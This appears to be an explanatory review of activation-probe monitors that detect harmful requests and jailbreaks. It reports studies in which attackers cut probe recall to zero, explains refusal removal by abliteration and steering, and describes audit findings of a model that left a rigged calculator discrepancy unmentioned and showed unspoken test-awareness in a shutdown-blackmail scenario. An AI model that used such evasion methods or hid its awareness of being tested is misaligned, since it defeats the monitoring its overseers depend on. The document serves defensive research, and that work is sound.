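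For any one kind of conversation, 7 to 11 examples typically gave a probe half the improvement that more data could bring. But probes trained on one kind of conversation scored only 0.86 on the other kinds for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. Leaving out a kind of conversation is therefore a bigger concern for a developer than having too few examples of each.

The trained probe gives a reading for each token, and the monitor has to turn these readings into a decision. Some monitors use only the reading at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. Others use readings from the answer as the model writes it. In this second approach, the label on a training example covers the whole conversation, but the probe has to score each part of an answer before the rest is written. Researchers at Anthropic worked on this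 problem.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train the probe by giving most weight to the tokens that best show whether a conversation is harmful. The probe can then treat the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless. During training they also average the probe's readings over a sliding window of tokens, so one odd token counts for much less than a harmful passage. With a window of three, readings of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 average about 0.37, while readings of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.8.

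### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and its developer will accept false alarms on 1 percent of the harmless ones. The developer sets the monitor's threshold so that 100 harmless requests score above it. If 90 harmful requests also score above it, the monitor's recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, is 90 percent at a 1 percent false-positive rate, and 100 of its 190 alarms are false. If the chatbot received only 10 harmful requests and the same 10,000 harmless ones, the monitor would catch nine of the harmful requests, and 100 of its 109 alarms would be false.

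A monitor's recall can change abruptly with its detection threshold. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, built a monitor from SAE features to detect code in SQL, a database language. Without an attacker, it detected none of the SQL at a 1 percent false-positive rate and all of it at 2 percent.

The false-positive rate also depends on who uses the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set a probe's threshold to block 1 percent of a collection of general instructions. The same threshold blocked 26 percent of harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones. If all 10,000 harmless requests in the example were of this kind, they would set off 2,600 false alarms instead of 100. A monitor tuned on ordinary conversation could therefore be a serious nuisance to people who work in computer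 security, for example.

False alarms matter less if an alarm only triggers a second check. Cunningham and colleagues' system screens every conversation with a probe and sends suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check, which determines whether the system refuses, so the probe's threshold can be low. An earlier version screened conversations with a small text classifier instead and sent about 10 percent of them to the second check.

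### Unfamiliar jailbreaks

Bailey and colleagues trained probes on harmless conversations and harmful ones that contained no jailbreaks, then tested them on jailbreaks that had succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The better probes usually caught at least 90 percent of these at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Probes that read activations from the model's answer did best. The simplest design, which uses the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless conversations, did worse.

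In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) got poorer results from probes that read only the last token of the prompt. These probes were also trained on plain requests, but they were tested on harmful requests inside ready-made jailbreak templates. The table gives results as percentages, and its harmless prompts are ones that sound dangerous.

| Model | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught from last token | Harmless prompts flagged from last token | Jailbreaks caught from whole prompt | Harmless prompts flagged from whole prompt |
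|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

A larger probe did not reliably help. Doda could locate the original request inside 279 of the missed jailbreaks. The probe that missed them had given a high reading at the words of the request in every case, but the reading had dropped by the last token, which is where the monitor checked it. Raising an alarm at any high reading would not work, because it flagged every harmless prompt in the test as well as every jailbreak.

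The last two columns of the table come from a method that tracks how activations change over the whole prompt. It fits one statistical model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, then compares how well each explains the sequence. Doda offers this as a diagnosis of the problem, not a finished monitor, and did not test it against attempts to evade it. Still, the method improved detection and reduced false alarms at the same time, which moving a threshold cannot do.

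Several differences may explain the gap between the two studies. Bailey and colleagues' best probes read activations from the model's answer. Their test included only jailbreaks that had worked, while Doda counted every request wrapped in a jailbreak, whether or not it worked. The harmless prompts in Doda's test were also harder to distinguish from harmful ones.

### Attackers who can see the model or the monitor's scores

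Bailey and colleagues found that attackers with access to the model and the monitor's scores could optimise their attacks to cut the monitor's recall from 100 percent to 0 and still get harmful answers 90 percent of the time. Over more than 70 rounds of retraining, the monitor came to detect every earlier attack, but the attackers could always find another that it missed. Harmful activations evidently take many forms, and a probe trained to detect 70 of them may still miss others.

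Training the model to be easier to monitor was more promising. The researchers kept a probe fixed and adjusted the model so that the probe's readings stayed correct under attack. Attacks then took about 10 hours of computing to succeed instead of 10 minutes, and their success rate fell from 95 to 35 percent, but the probe's recall still ended at zero.

Evading the monitor also made some answers worse. When Gemma 2 2B had to write SQL without setting off a monitor for SQL, it still produced SQL, but the code was wrong more often as the monitor read more layers. This fits the earlier argument that hiding what a request is about may spoil the answer. The researchers saw no such decline for ordinary harmful requests, which are easier to answer than a database problem. Monitors may therefore protect better against misuse that requires difficult reasoning, though one coding task on a small model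 is weak evidence for that.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Bailey and colleagues add that some probe designs are more robust than others. MATS, a research training programme, describes an experiment on models trained to evade monitors. Monitors that judged each token separately were highly vulnerable, but those that used the highest reading across tokens or an attention-based probe resisted evasion. Using the highest reading can cause false alarms, as Doda found, although that probe was trained only on last tokens. A probe trained from the start to use the highest reading might perform better.

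Reading the answer does not guarantee robustness either. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that read the start of the answer against attackers who could search for a low score. The probe caught 65 percent of attempts on a Llama model and none on a Mistral model.

Different kinds of monitors may fail on different inputs. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hostile instructions. An attacker with full access reduced a single-layer probe's recall from 100 to about 48 percent at a 5 percent false-positive rate, but the same attack reduced a text classifier's recall only from 62.5 to 60 percent. The text classifier was much weaker than the probe before the attack, so using both would offer more protection than using either alone.

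Alotaibi and Ahmed report a comparison less favorable to probes. Their probe on a middle layer of Vicuna 7B, a weakly aligned model, blocked 89 percent of plain harmful requests but none of the requests from an attacker who could check the probe's verdict. A separate language model trained to screen text blocked 96 percent under the same kind of attack, although a different attack succeeded against it 19 percent of the time.

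More worryingly, the probe also blocked only 30 of 700 attack prompts that the attacker had prepared without consulting the probe or trying to fool it. The attacker could see the model's output probabilities, so this was not a prompt-only test. In this case, wording that got past the model's refusal also hid the harm from the probe. On Llama 2, the corresponding probe blocked many more prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so a high block rate can be due to weak attacks as much as to a good monitor.

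These results conflict with Bailey and colleagues' 90 percent recall on successful jailbreaks. This may be partly because Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe read activations from one layer while the model processed the prompt, whereas Bailey and colleagues' best probes read activations from many layers across the whole answer.

### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield, an earlier detector, measures activations along two directions, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It takes each measurement from a single layer and raises an alarm only if both are high. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that attackers with full access to the model and the detector succeeded in about half of their attempts, whereas JBShield's creators had reported no successes.

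However, the attacked prompts' readings along the refusal direction changed unusually between layers. At layer 18 of Llama 3 8B, they lay between those of harmless and harmful requests, but by layer 32 they had moved towards the harmful ones. Ordinary harmless and harmful requests had more consistent readings. Derya and Sunar built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), that looks for this inconsistency.

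RTV measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 readings. It then calculates how far these readings are from those of typical harmless requests, and separately from those of typical harmful ones:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f is the list of 15 readings, μ is the average list for the group, and Σ records how much the readings vary and how they vary together. If the smaller of the two distances is above a threshold, RTV raises an alarm.

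In an invented example, RTV uses one reading from each of two layers. Harmless requests average (0.1, 0.1) and harmful ones average (0.5, 0.5), and each reading typically varies by 0.1, independently of the other. A disguised request reads (0.1, 0.5). It differs from each group's average by 0.4 in one reading, which is four times the typical variation, so its distance from each group is 4. RTV with a threshold of 3 would flag it, but a detector that read only the first layer could not distinguish it from an average harmless request.

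A plain harmful request at (0.5, 0.5) would not set off an alarm, because RTV leaves such requests for the model to refuse. It detects tampering with the refusal signal, not harm itself, so it would be of little use on a model that no longer refused. One advantage is that its developer needs only plain requests, not examples of jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar used 100 of each kind, and 20 of each worked nearly as well.

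Against the attack that had defeated JBShield, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all 164 attack prompts at a 5 percent false-positive rate and 81 percent of them at a 1 percent rate. A new attack designed with full knowledge of RTV succeeded on 7 percent of requests and needed 13 times as much computing as the attack on JBShield.

Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, because they say suppressing refusal makes a request look less harmless. This is hard to follow, since their refusal direction points from harmless requests towards harmful ones, and suppressing refusal should normally make a request look more harmless. Their other explanation is more plausible. They suggest that later layers transform the activation in ways that an attacker who controls its reading at one layer cannot easily control. The attacker then has to get 15 linked readings right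 at once.

The 7 percent also depends on how long the attackers searched. Most attempts failed after using nearly all the permitted steps. The successful ones took far fewer on average, which suggests that some requests are easier to disguise, but a longer or better search might succeed more often. The test covered one model, and the attackers could change only the text. Bailey and colleagues also let attackers change the numbers that represent the input tokens, and nobody has tried that against RTV.

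RTV was less reliable on some familiar jailbreaks. It caught every example of five of the nine types tested, but only 58 percent of one type, in which another language model writes the jailbreak in natural prose. JBShield scored 77 percent on that type after training on examples of it. A developer worried about fluent jailbreaks would need something besides RTV. At this setting, RTV also raises false alarms on about one ordinary request in 20.

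### Attackers who have only prompts

Attackers who can only send prompts may still learn something about a monitor. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can query the monitor, or a stand-in for it, from those who cannot. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025), attackers who could not see the model's internals made a probe miss 0 to 12 percent of high-stakes conversations at first, and up to 64 percent once they had feedback on its verdicts.

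A public chatbot gives attackers some of this kind of feedback whenever it refuses. A developer could reveal less by sending suspicious conversations for later review instead of blocking them, but then the user would get the harmful answer. If one answer could do serious damage, as with instructions for making a weapon, a developer would probably rather block it and let attackers learn from the refusal.

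The largest 2026 test in which attackers could use only prompts targeted a system that Cunningham and colleagues built for commercial use. The system screens conversations with a probe, then checks the suspicious ones with a probe and a text classifier together. Human attackers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

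Attackers also found serious weaknesses less often in the new system than in three earlier systems without probes. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the oldest of these, or about 19 per million, and about 9 per million on the next two. The improvement can't be attributed to the probe alone, because the text classifier also protected the new system. In a separate test on a fixed set of jailbreaks, probes did about as well as small text classifiers while adding almost no compute, and combining the two worked better than either alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that probes complement text classifiers, though both have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of input.

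A universal jailbreak may still exist even though testers found none in 1,700 hours. Expert attackers outside the paid test had found universal jailbreaks for the last of the earlier systems, with much effort and automated tools. Imperfect monitoring can still make an attack less useful. Two kinds of disguise that could get past the oldest system cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent, so an attacker using them would have received advice from a much less capable model.

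Companies that run open-weight models are more exposed to evasion, even if their own users can only send prompts. An attacker can download the same model, train a stand-in probe and practise evading it in private. Bailey and colleagues found that attacks designed to evade one monitor often evaded others on the same model, so keeping the real probe secret might not help. The developer of a closed model has this problem only if the weights leak.

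## Deployed models and public releases

By early 2026, Google was running probes in public versions of its Gemini models, and Anthropic had tried a probe-based system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Both companies keep these models' weights private. Meanwhile, other people were publishing thousands of open models with their refusal behavior removed.

### What a probe adds to a text classifier

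The system that Cunningham and colleagues built looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When its probe flags a conversation, a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the conversation too. The final score is

0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (text classifier's score),

where both scores are log-odds. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the total is 0.65, or a 66 percent probability of harm.

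A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations it reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token.

The table compares the system with three earlier ones that used only text classifiers.

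| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Share of live requests refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
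| A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe accounts for essentially all of the new system's cost savings. In the third system, the small classifier made up about 77 percent of the cost, and the larger one processed about 10 percent of the traffic. Removing the small classifier and having the larger one process only 5.5 percent of the traffic, as it does in the new system, would cut the cost from 27.8 to about 3.5.

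The probe did not reduce refusals. The system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month-long trial, from December 2025 to January 2026, that scored live requests in the background. Out of a million requests, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the text classifier, and the system would have refused 500. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of false refusals is below 0.05 percent. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this figure with the 0.38 percent that Anthropic published for its original classifiers in 2025, but two of the text-only systems in the table refused fewer requests than the one with the probe. The probe was also more likely to flag harmless scientific questions.

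The results from human testers are weaker evidence than they look. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the two before it, at about 8.8 serious weaknesses per million attempts, testers would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48 percent of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed. The one serious weakness took 30 hours to find, but a single case is little evidence of how long the next one would take.

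The fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak conversations provides better evidence that the probe improves detection. A probe and a text classifier together did better on it than either alone, and better than a pair of text classifiers. This seems to be because the probe and the text classifier made different mistakes, whereas two text classifiers tended to make the same ones. That is a little surprising, since the probe was trained on another text classifier's labels. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting of the two scores on the test conversations, which inflates the result, but a simple average did nearly as well.

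Human testing may soon be a poor measure of how secure a classifier is. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks for its classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It compared an automated system's results with those of people seeking the rewards it offered between April and September for breaking its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. If the judgement is right, 1,700 hours of human effort is less reassuring than it was in January, since well-funded attackers can presumably automate their work too.

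### Probes for computer crime

Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions on weapons of mass destruction, so in this respect the subject is easier to monitor than computer security. Someone defending a network asks many of the same questions as someone attacking it, and both sound like ordinary programmers.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's attempt to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with probes that read a user's prompt at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was length, because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The simplest probe averages its readings over the whole prompt, so enough harmless text can hide a short harmful request. For example, if 20 harmful tokens each read 5, the harmless tokens around them each read −1, and any average above zero sets off an alarm, the probe catches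 the request in a prompt of 100 tokens, where the average is 0.2, but misses it in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, where the average is −0.99.

The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which is 5 for both prompts in the example. A long harmless prompt has many more windows, and any of them might score high by accident. A related design that picked out the highest individual readings flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts. Training probes directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

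The next table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read the prompts as text and judged them. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Type of prompt | Averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
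| Plain harmful requests missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Harmful requests in long prompts missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Harmful requests built up over several turns missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Harmful requests rewritten as stories missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, Flash, and did better on known jailbreaks and harmless security questions. Flash was much better at spotting harm that emerged gradually or was retold as a story. The two are therefore worth combining, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and Flash checks only those that score between two thresholds. One such combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

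Google's researchers say this work informed the probes now running in Gemini, so the deployed versions may perform differently. They also say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt. The table supports this, since the preferred probe missed more than 40% of the rewritten requests.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that also monitors the model's answers, built by Reflection AI for its model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each token's score depends on what came before. Most probes learn from one label per conversation, but this one learned from more than a million separately labelled passages so that it could react to a harmful request and then lower its score if the model refused.

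The probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages at a threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of a set of difficult harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same material as text, caught 72.7 percent. The same labelling procedure produced both the training and the test data, which probably explains part of the probe's lead. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that outside testers had designed against Beam, the probe reduced the share that succeeded from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The testers had adapted their attacks to the model, not to the probe. An attack also counted as blocked if the alarm came at any time before the response ended, which could be too late if an agent had already acted.

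Alfano and colleagues built the probe into two existing programs for running language models, so a company that hosts an open model for its customers could use the same approach. Running the probe slowed the system by only 0.6 percent with 64 users at a time, though it required an extra processor.

### Reading activations before release

Developers also look inside a model before the public can use it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They start with two copies of the model. The first copy receives an activation and describes it in words. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training improves both copies by reducing the error, and the researchers report their success as

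1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h is the activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect copies would score 1. Their versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An auditor can read these descriptions without deciding in advance what to look for, as a probe would require, or working out what each entry in an SAE's dictionary means. But the descriptions often contain false details. One of them, written about a text on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers treat the descriptions as a source of ideas to check by other means.

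Some of these ideas were right. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, so the auditors searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that, and a separate method for tracing the model's calculations supported this explanation.

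The auditors also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him or mention a test in its written reasoning, but the situation appeared in the descriptions as a "constructed scenario". In ten of 16 evaluations, such signs appeared in more than 5 percent of conversations. The model never voiced suspicion in seven of those ten. The auditors also found signs in two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations.

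Nobody can check directly what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as expected. The measure rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look like real requests. They recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate the probability that a model suspects it is being tested.

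This work is aimed at faults in the model's own behaviour and only indirectly at outside attackers. If a model refuses more reliably when it suspects a test, its developer will overestimate its safeguards, and attackers will find it easier to jailbreak than the tests predicted. The developer could notice this problem from descriptions of the model's activations. The audits did not establish that Opus 4.6 behaves this way.

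Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their code and trained versions for several open models, so outsiders can now read those models in the same way and also change them. To change a model, someone edits a description and has the second copy turn the original and edited versions back into activations. The difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector. The researchers used this method to make Opus 4.6 end a couplet with a mouse instead of a rabbit, which worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd verse. For open models, this tool can therefore be used for both reading and steering, as a simple direction can, although it steers less precisely.

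Anthropic intends to do more of this work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar shift to practical problems at Google DeepMind, where several of them also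 worked on the Gemini probes.

These priorities affect the balance between attackers and defenders. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors that read text will miss more of it. Access to activations will then be more useful, and developers of closed models have that access while their users don't.

### Altered copies of open models

In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The site took down one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others were still there in November. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". His concern may be valid, but his company sells protection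 against the attacks he is worried about.

The count shows that people routinely alter open models outside research experiments, but it is a poor measure of what legibility contributes. It combines models made by abliteration, which depends on locating a refusal direction, with "uncensored" models made by further training, which doesn't. It probably also counts some models several times, because people often upload the same altered model in different sizes and file formats. It leaves out altered models whose makers didn't label them.

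Download figures would show how popular these models are, but not how much harm they do. They would count a criminal's download the same as one by a hobbyist who dislikes being lectured, a researcher testing a defence, or a security team whose legitimate questions the original model kept refusing. They would also leave out copies that people share privately.

Researchers could learn more by tracking what happens when developers start releasing models whose refusal is hard to locate. They could count how many altered versions appear, and how many of their makers use further training instead of abliteration. They would need to compare models of similar ability and popularity, because people rarely alter models they don't want to use.

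Before publishing a model's weights, developers can try to strip its safeguards themselves, by editing the model and by training it further, and report how much effort it took and how well the stripped model still worked. After release, a bad result can no longer change the decision to publish.

After a model's release, the websites that distribute altered versions and the companies that run them for paying customers have some control over its use. The companies matter most for the largest models, which need far more hardware than most people own. They could probably monitor even a model that no longer refuses anything, because Zhao and colleagues found that the internal representation of harmfulness they studied survived training to accept harmful instructions. But the companies would have to choose to monitor, and some of their customers may have picked the model because nobody was monitoring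 it.
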